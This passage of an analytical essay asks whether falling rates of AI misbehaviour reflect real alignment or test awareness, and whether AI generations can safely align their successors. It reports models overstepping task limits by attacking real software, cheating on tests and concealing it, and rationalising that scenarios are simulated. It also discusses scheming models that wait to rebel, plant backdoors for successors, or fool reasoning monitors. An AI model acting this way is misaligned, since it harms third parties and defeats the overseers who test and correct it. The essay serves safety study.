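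Suppose Mythos 5.2 has the same tendencies as Mythos 5 but never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in at least 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. The 43% comes from different tests, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise than a typical audit, but the gap between 43% and 92% is large enough that awareness probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

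Starting from Mythos 5 exaggerates the fall, however. Anthropic describes the model as an outlier on tests of this kind, and almost any model would have looked good after it. Anthropic did not know this in advance. The Mythos 5 system card had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the later British scenarios Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. (Most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning, so its true rate may be higher.) Anthropic later admitted that its testing had never included a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and had no permitted solution.

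It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests. This should help it catch another model that misbehaves as Mythos 5 did, but it also makes future scores on these exercises less informative about how models behave in other situations. A developer that sees a bad result will try to fix it, and the fix may work only in the situations it tested. Some of the improvement must have another cause, though, because Opus 5 came out before either UK AISI or Anthropic had reported any of these incidents.

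### Covert action and cheating

The study of o3 and o4-mini by OpenAI and Apollo Research compared each model before and after training against covert action, so it is more direct evidence of what training can do. Across 26 evaluations, covert action fell about thirtyfold. The reduction was much smaller in conversations resembling those of ordinary users, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, and OpenAI did not fully understand why. The two measures use different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a smaller improvement in more realistic conversations if some of the larger improvement came from models recognising tests.

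OpenAI also found that ordinary reinforcement learning to improve capabilities made models more aware of being tested. When the researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, it took covert actions less often. Each new generation could therefore score better than the last even if its motives were no better.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes test awareness rising from Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's measure, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the share was highest in scenarios involving shutdown, a high degree of autonomy or the discovery of wrongdoing. Those are the scenarios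 where developers most need to know how a model would really behave.

Cheating on difficult work is easier to observe, because evaluators can often check how a model obtained its result. METR tested agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and reported in May that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more were illegitimate. This figure is a minimum because it excludes any cheating METR missed. Agents searched for hidden test cases and wrote self-modifying exploits, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

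OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was worse. METR evaluated it in June and found the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks that take people about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating can therefore make a new generation look far more capable than it is, as well as less trustworthy.

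### Better motives, or better at pleasing the grader?

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which Boaz Barak of OpenAI published in March 2026, plots his intuitions instead of data. In one graph, models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the stakes. He pointed to improvement on several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules for behaviour. The unsolved problems he listed include dishonesty, reward hacking and models' vulnerability to people who try to trick them. He thought the best news was the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which allows developers to use models to monitor other models.

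Critics objected that Barak was describing only the misalignment that people detect. Developers train against the bad behaviour they can see, so it will tend to disappear even if nothing else improves. Barak agreed that tests and monitoring miss things, but argued that they are useful enough to limit the gap between how aligned models appear and how aligned they are. His critics think the gap could be very large, because models may already have hidden long-term goals or may develop such goals once they are capable enough to hide them.

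Another objection concerned the graph's scale. If capability multiplies while alignment improves by equal steps, alignment falls further behind. Barak accepted that a logarithmic scale might make more sense, so that each tenfold rise in capability would require cutting the probability of error by some factor. He did not specify the factor. After three tenfold rises, the error rate would need to be eight times lower if the factor were two, but a thousand times lower if it were ten.

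If Paul Christiano is right that models are learning to game the grading, training will improve the behaviour the grader can see. It might not improve behaviour the grader can't see, or might make it worse by teaching models that appearances are what count. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a harmless example from OpenAI. An automated grader gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on those models' outputs, and soon several models were fixated on creatures.

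Asking a model to behave may not help. In an experiment that MIRI describes, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Mythos 5's reasoning about the GitHub maintainer fits Christiano's account. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, though many real programmers keep one. Every invalid argument they found supported continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model finish the task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm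 this.

Anthropic has those details, and its findings are more encouraging. It found some biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't increase over the course of training, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. There would be less reason to expect that improvement if models were only learning to satisfy particular graders. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across the company's released models.

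Both accounts could be partly right, since training could give a model better motives in most situations and also make it good at satisfying graders. The accounts differ most on what models do when they think nobody is checking, and there is little evidence about that. In Anthropic's study of a different incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that what the model says depends partly on its audience, although it doesn't show that its actions do.

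Developers could learn more by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes, as OpenAI and Apollo did with o3 and o4-mini. If they did this with every new model and misbehaviour still kept falling, that would be much stronger evidence for Barak's account than another decline in the rate measured without suppressing awareness.

### Why a lower rate may not mean a lower risk

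Even a real decline in misbehaviour can leave the total harm unchanged or higher. Roughly, the expected harm from a generation is

rate of misbehaviour × number of opportunities × average harm each time.

The work done by OpenAI's agents grew elevenfold between May and October 2026. If opportunities for misbehaviour grew that much, the rate of misbehaviour would have to fall by 91% to keep the number of incidents the same. On Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate fell by 92% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, and a fall of that size would only just offset the growth.

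The average harm per failure may also be rising. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have finished a task. In 2026 models attacked real companies and strangers' software. One failure by a model building its successor could do much more damage than thousands of failures by a chatbot.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of a British test, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%. The test ran 100 scenarios three times each, which makes it weaker evidence than 300 different scenarios would be. If a company gave the model 100,000 similar tasks, a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 attempts.

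Some failures are far rarer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of catching at least one such failure, and a 95% chance would require around 70,000 runs. Anthropic later found a seventh run among transcripts the first search had missed. It then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

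Past models may also be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but acknowledges that a model's tendencies could change suddenly with scale. A similar change had already occurred on the British test, where the attack rate rose from 8% to 60% between two models released within weeks of each other.

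Most of these tests measure recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish the assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task or of attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents it investigated. Recklessness could disappear while scheming became more common, because a scheming model has good reason not to attack a stranger's project for a test score.

Monitoring might catch some of what tests miss, but misleading reasoning can defeat it. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

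Anthropic's estimates of risk have not fallen along with the rates of misbehaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised its estimate to "low" in August and kept it there for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 system card attributes this to greater uncertainty after the incidents, even though the model did better than Mythos 5 on the tests designed to reproduce them. In November the rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, despite its much better sandbox score. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

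## Can each generation be trusted to align the next?

People do much of the work of finding and correcting models' misbehaviour, but they expect to leave more and more of it to other models. If every generation could reliably align the next, people would have to align only one generation themselves, and the number of generations after it would hardly matter.

### The chain argument

A September 2025 post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, makes this case in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes that it is nearly certain. The argument has three premises:

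- People can build a first system that does research about as well as they do and that they can trust.
- Each system builds a successor only slightly more capable than itself.
- The labour that goes into checking successors grows along with their capability.

If all three hold, no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, so the problem need not get much harder as capability rises. Clymer's plan for handing safety research to AI relies on the same idea, since he would let any systems that met his conditions for trust align later generations.

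Suppose developers have agents that can do machine learning research that would take a human expert 12 months. They check that the agents follow instructions on this work, then ask them to build an agent that people can trust with 24-month tasks. The plan works only if building that agent is itself a 12-month task. The 24-month agent then builds one that people can trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy, and so on.

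Weaker agents could oversee a stronger one in at least two ways. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent. They could also test it on problems they can't solve but already have the answers to, such as forecasting questions taken from historical records.

The first system only has to follow instructions reliably on hard research tasks. It doesn't have to be trustworthy with unlimited power, a standard the post calls the "god emperor test". An AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when it could do anything it liked. Most people would fail, including a seemingly kind college friend of the post's author who said he would replace everyone alive with matter optimised for pleasure. The first system's successors could become more trustworthy over time, much as Redwood Research hopes in its "Basin of Good Deference".

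### Trusting the first system

Some evidence suggests that instruction-following generalises well. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them when programming or working in other languages. According to the post, this is because a pretrained model already has the concept and needs little further training. The post also raises the question of why a model that followed instructions on year-long research tasks in training would stop doing so on similar tasks afterward.

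One commenter replied that an agent people could trust with a year of research would be more like a solution to alignment than anything that existed, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A developer can automatically check whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a change to a model will make it more obedient or better at evading oversight. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because the graders couldn't tell the difference. A model could similarly learn to give convincing but wrong arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

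Yudkowsky put a similar objection to Clymer. In his example, a foundation is badly wrong about AI, and its judges keep awarding essay prizes to people who reassure them. A model trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them too. Clymer answered that developers could train agents mostly on problems with checkable answers, then fine-tune them to revise their opinions as the most reasonable people do. After enough work, the agents should reach conclusions about as good as people would have reached with much more time. Good reasoning is a better target than agreement with the judges, because people can sometimes recognise it without knowing where it will lead. But the plan still depends on the agents reasoning as honestly about a successor as they did in training.

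Yudkowsky and Soares think a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and would admit this if it were honest. They think the plan therefore requires an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, which would be too dangerous to trust before somebody had solved alignment. The post replies that no single agent has to be that smart, because thousands of agents that can each do a year of research could together outperform any genius.

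*The IABIED statement is not literally true* takes this reply to an extreme. It imagines billions of copies of the minds of a few able, cooperative people, running at 100 times human speed, and concludes that they would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war. This is a good reason to think superhuman ability doesn't require a superhuman individual. But people know much less about a language model's motives than they would about the motives of friends whose minds they copied.

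So the case for a trustworthy first system depends on whether models of roughly human ability scheme. The post concedes that this could go either way. That is enough to argue against near certainty, but a company about to hand over its research would need much better odds.

### How small steps could add up

Even if the first system is aligned, its successors might not be. A commenter suggested, for illustration, that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step from one system to the next. Clymer described a chain in which a simulated researcher who can do three months of work builds one who can do six, and so on up to many decades. Eight doublings turn three months into 64 years. Alignment would have an 85% chance of surviving all eight at 98% per step, and a 43% chance at 90% per step.

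This calculation treats alignment as something a system either has or lacks. The same commenter thought it might instead consist of thousands of separate lessons about particular cases, with each level of capability bringing new kinds of problems. An overseer that has learned not to invent facts may be no better than one that hasn't at dealing with a successor that flatters people. If alignment works this way, there may be no smooth path from an AI that keeps honest accounts to one that can run an enormous engineering project without seizing control. Computer security is a discouraging precedent, because engineers constantly fix holes while new features open others.

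A successor's authority can also jump even when its capability grows smoothly. In Clymer's chain, the three-month researcher can closely control the six-month one while it does short tasks, but must eventually trust it to build the 12-month one. A scheming model could behave well on every short task and wait for that moment. Clymer hopes overseers could detect such a plan in the model's thinking, and thinks most of the work people have to do is preventing this deception in the earliest systems.

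A sincere model might do badly with new authority too. A commenter on Clymer's essay gave the example of a sincerely kind musician who is put in charge of an economy and wrecks it. Clymer replied that the agents would be following instructions, so they wouldn't need to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. But if they make most of the decisions about their successors, they will have to interpret their instructions in cases that nobody foresaw. An agent that can manage a year-long project is also probably a general reasoner, which could question why it is doing the work.

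OpenAI ran an early test of small steps. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where "student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's answers, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

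GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. That is discouraging, because developers use such predictions to shape how chatbots behave.

Burns and colleagues then put two intermediate models between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, with each model learning from the answers of the one before. On chess puzzles, this worked substantially better than a single jump, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. This pattern makes sense, because smaller steps address the difficulty of wide gaps, which had been the main problem only in chess. Predicting preferences went badly even when the gap was small.

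The students copied only some of their supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer. But when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap was widest. This is useful if the student is honest and knows better than its supervisor, but it would encourage a student with hidden aims to overrule the supervisor.

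None of these students had a reason to deceive, so the experiments are better evidence about whether knowledge can pass along a chain than about whether honesty can. Engels' later model of oversight included an adversary, and in that model, adding steps helped only up to a point.

### Whether checking keeps up

As AI systems do more work, people will find that work harder to evaluate, but the systems will also do more of the evaluating. The post gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture a star's energy. Nobody would expect people to inspect a superintelligence's work on one, so a slightly weaker superintelligence would do it. Whether people could trust the inspector would depend on the system that had trained it, and so on back to the system that people aligned themselves.

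Extra labour may not speed up research that has to proceed one step at a time, so ten agents with three months each can't necessarily do what one agent could do in 30 months. The post says this may matter and suggests that AI systems could arrange a short pause, since a year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human work. Clymer called his own chain inefficient and offered it mainly to show how safety could survive several handovers. He expected early AI systems to train their successors much as people do now, and to find better methods later.

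Extra checkers also help little if they have the same flaw as the system they are checking. Clymer suggested a varied population of agents that would tend to fail in different ways and could catch one another's failures. Since more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, a developer would have to deliberately preserve that variety.

A simple equation shows what correction has to achieve. Let uₙ be the share of generation n's work that makes its successors less trustworthy. Suppose a fraction r of this problem reaches the next generation, after checking, and that each generation also adds a new amount l by accident. Then

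uₙ₊₁ = r·uₙ + l.

If r is below 1, the share approaches l / (1 − r). When l is one percentage point, the share settles at 2% if r is 0.5 and at 10% if r is 0.9, whether the first generation starts at zero or at 20%. If r is 1, the share rises by one point every generation, even if the first generation starts at zero.

Whether the first system is flawed therefore doesn't determine whether its successors will be good. People have to get the process of correction right, and the first system matters in the long run mainly because it takes over that process. Before handing it over, a developer should want to know both how often the system misbehaves and how reliably it finds and removes flaws in a model slightly stronger than itself, since a low rate of misbehaviour is little evidence of that skill.

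### The argument from a single decisive attempt

Gradual correction works only while people can survive their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome depends on the first AI able to defeat its makers. Developers can see a weaker system fail, change their methods and try again, but once an AI can defeat them, a failure may leave nobody to try again. The lessons of weaker systems might not apply to that AI, because those systems were never able to defeat their makers.

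The post illustrates how an AI's options might change with the example of an AI that controls advanced military technology and could replace people with puppets that constantly praise its helpfulness. No developer could have trained it to reject this option, because no situation in training would have offered it.

The main reply is that capability and authority arrive gradually. An AI research agent that could perhaps work its way to power differs greatly from an AI that commands an autonomous army and has orders to do whatever it thinks best. To take over, the research agent would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on. Reasonably good habits of obedience might be enough to prevent that.

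Paul Christiano thinks AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because people deliberately steer breeding. The comparison with natural selection suggests that training can badly miss its target, since evolution shaped humans to reproduce and they invented contraception. But if the smartest friendly people kept carefully breeding humans for friendliness, Christiano thinks this would plausibly work until humans were far more capable than they are now. As in the post's chain, each generation would choose the traits of the next.

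Gradual growth in capability can still lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a scheming model will rebel only if its chance of success is above 50%, and that this chance starts at 5% and rises by ten percentage points with each generation. The first five generations behave perfectly, giving developers no failures to learn from, and the sixth rebels even though it is barely more capable than the fifth.

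Other misaligned models would be less patient. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no apparent prospect of defeating their makers, and developers learned a lot from them. People can improve their methods before the decisive generation if most dangerous motives show up early in clumsy behaviour like this, but fixing the visible failures may do little if the dangerous models are the patient ones. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics therefore depends less on how smoothly capability grows than on whether the models most likely to rebel would reveal themselves early.

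A smooth transition could also end badly without any decisive attempt. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a future in which people at first keep AI roughly aligned or under control and set Earth aside as a protected zone. AI systems coordinate their economy in ways too fast and complicated for ordinary humans to join. The post's prediction, made without great confidence, is that ordinary humans would still die out within decades.

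### When one generation would help or corrupt another

An AI that can't escape human control might still help a later one do so. Carlsmith examined this possibility in 2023 with three imaginary models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, trained a year apart. GPT-6 secretly wants to create something called data structure X. It can't escape, and OpenAI uses it for alignment research under constant monitoring. GPT-8 will be able to escape. GPT-6 might preserve its goal through training by behaving well, but this gains it nothing unless GPT-8 also wants X.

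GPT-6 could try to give GPT-7 its goal and rely on GPT-7 to pass it on. It would have to know how to shape another model's goals and have a chance to do so unnoticed, perhaps by deliberately doing worse work. GPT-7 would then have to do the same. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the goal would reach GPT-8 only a quarter of the time. A schemer has an alignment problem of its own, and many of the objections to the chain argument also apply to its plans.

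GPT-6 would have a much easier task if all three models had similar goals by default because their designs and training were similar. It could then help GPT-8 escape, for example by leaving a backdoor in its code, without having to influence GPT-8's goals. The goals wouldn't have to match exactly. A model that aimed to make paperclips might empower one that aimed to make blue paperclips. Models with different goals might also cooperate as part of a bargain.

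Timing also affects the incentive to scheme. If a model cares only about the next six months and no successor can escape for a year, it has no reason to scheme for the sake of that escape. Carlsmith notes that faster AI progress may shorten the wait enough to matter. A shorter interval between generations could therefore give a model a reason to scheme even if its goals hadn't changed. Better security weakens the incentive, including for earlier generations, because GPT-6 has less to gain from helping GPT-8 if GPT-8 will probably fail.

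Ord warns that AI's growing role in AI research could let a single unaligned system deliberately corrupt every system after it. He adds that larger jumps in capability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from harm done by models of intermediate power. Carlsmith's analysis suggests that passing a specific goal down many generations would be difficult. It could be easier for a model to sabotage the methods for checking its successors. This would in effect raise r in the equation above, and if r stayed at 1 or more, misalignment would keep accumulating without anyone steering it.

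### Traits that pass through training data

A model could also influence its successor without intending to, because developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. The references to goblins that spread through OpenAI's models are a harmless example, and were visible to anyone who read the outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait could pass between models through data that seemed unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

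Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of them. Some students came to prefer the teacher's animal, though nothing in their training data mentioned it.

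The effect turned out to be fragile. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment to them. Nief and colleagues varied the size of the adjustment and found that traits passed on best at intermediate sizes, though the best size differed from animal to animal. When they trained all of a student's weights, as a developer can do in a full training run, the effect disappeared.

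The effect also depended on the student seeing text it had seen in training. The researchers trained one student with its usual opening instructions, which told it that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. When tested with the same instructions, it named wolves in about 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. Without instructions, it named them in only 13%. Switching off the learned adjustment only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

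These results make it less likely, though still possible, that a new flagship would accidentally inherit a hidden aim from innocuous data. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The tests also covered simple preferences in models far smaller than the frontier ones, and no teacher model was trying to pass on a trait. The dependence on context is also worrying, because a trait that appears only after certain words could escape tests that don't include them. An attacker, or perhaps a scheming model, might look for conditions in which the effect is strong.

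Ordinary data may be the more important route for misalignment to pass from one model to the next. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. If a developer trains a model on its predecessor's subtly faulty work, the new model could become worse in ways that have little to do with those faults. Filtering the data would help only if somebody could recognise the faults.

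### A race between finding and hiding misbehaviour

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* (2026) is a plain-language guide to an attempt by the research group EleutherAI to model what happens when all these influences operate at once. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool, which makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and an uncooperative pool, which makes them harder to oversee and correct. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. Human labour starts out large but becomes less important as AI labour grows.

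The cooperative pool sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but uncooperative systems hardly ever produce cooperative ones by accident. Monitoring also gets harder as AI systems become more complicated, even if none of them is trying to hide. The cooperative pool's advantage is that people and cooperative AI can find and fix uncooperative behaviour, while nothing in the model suppresses cooperative behaviour in the same way.

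The share of misbehaviour that people can see is

O = m / (m + e),

where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring and e is the stock of failures and tricks that monitoring doesn't cover. When people see more, they can fix more, which leaves more cooperative labour to improve monitoring. When uncooperative labour grows, it produces more ways to evade monitoring, so people see and fix less. Either process can reinforce itself.

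With EleutherAI's best guesses and no change in policy, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk. Slightly worse assumptions lead to a complete takeover, and any one of several changes would keep the share below 10%:

| Change, with everything else the same | Size needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|
| Less accidental production of uncooperative AI | About half the estimated rate |
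| Uncooperative AI reproduces less effectively than cooperative AI | About 30% less |
| More investment in monitoring | About 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing of the problems that monitoring finds | About 6 times as fast |

Fixing problems faster helps only up to a point, because people can fix only the problems they have noticed. Even extremely fast fixing only lowers the share to about 8%. Leakage and uncooperative AI's ability to reproduce itself affect the outcome more than its skill at evading detection.

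In EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share eventually reaches the same level even if people start with a smaller share or make fewer mistakes themselves. The equation above behaves the same way when r is below 1. This result challenges the idea that only the first system needs human assurance. But it follows partly from EleutherAI's assumption that leakage stays constant, which the group considers too rigid. If better-aligned systems make fewer accidental mistakes in building their successors, as the chain argument expects, a good start could have lasting benefits.

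The 25% estimate has other weaknesses. It treats all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that reproduces itself, which the group says isn't true yet. If only a tenth were of that kind, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The model also measures cooperation task by task, so a schemer that did honest work on every task until it could win would barely count as uncooperative. That makes the model a poor guide to the threat that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

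The model is more informative about failures that build up gradually. It has no single moment of handoff when people either keep control or lose it, and nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that crossover. A sudden rise in leakage, such as the one EleutherAI reads into *AI 2027*, would usually cause a visible jump in misbehaviour, because the new uncooperative systems would need time to get better at hiding.

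Warning signs would help predict whether the transition ends well, but they couldn't be conclusive. Of the futures EleutherAI sampled, 35% ended well. That share was 60% where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, and 29% where it was higher. But every good future had a bad counterpart, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points.

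Developers could learn more by testing old models again with new methods. EleutherAI found in Anthropic's published reports that newer audits turn up more misbehaviour in the same model, so earlier audits had missed some. If new audits of an old model eventually stopped finding more, people would have a better idea of the total. The group therefore recommends preserving old models, audit methods and records of how developers used them. It also suggests building new AI with older, better-proven models instead of the newest ones. This would slow a company down somewhat, but the company would know more about each model before using it to help build the next.
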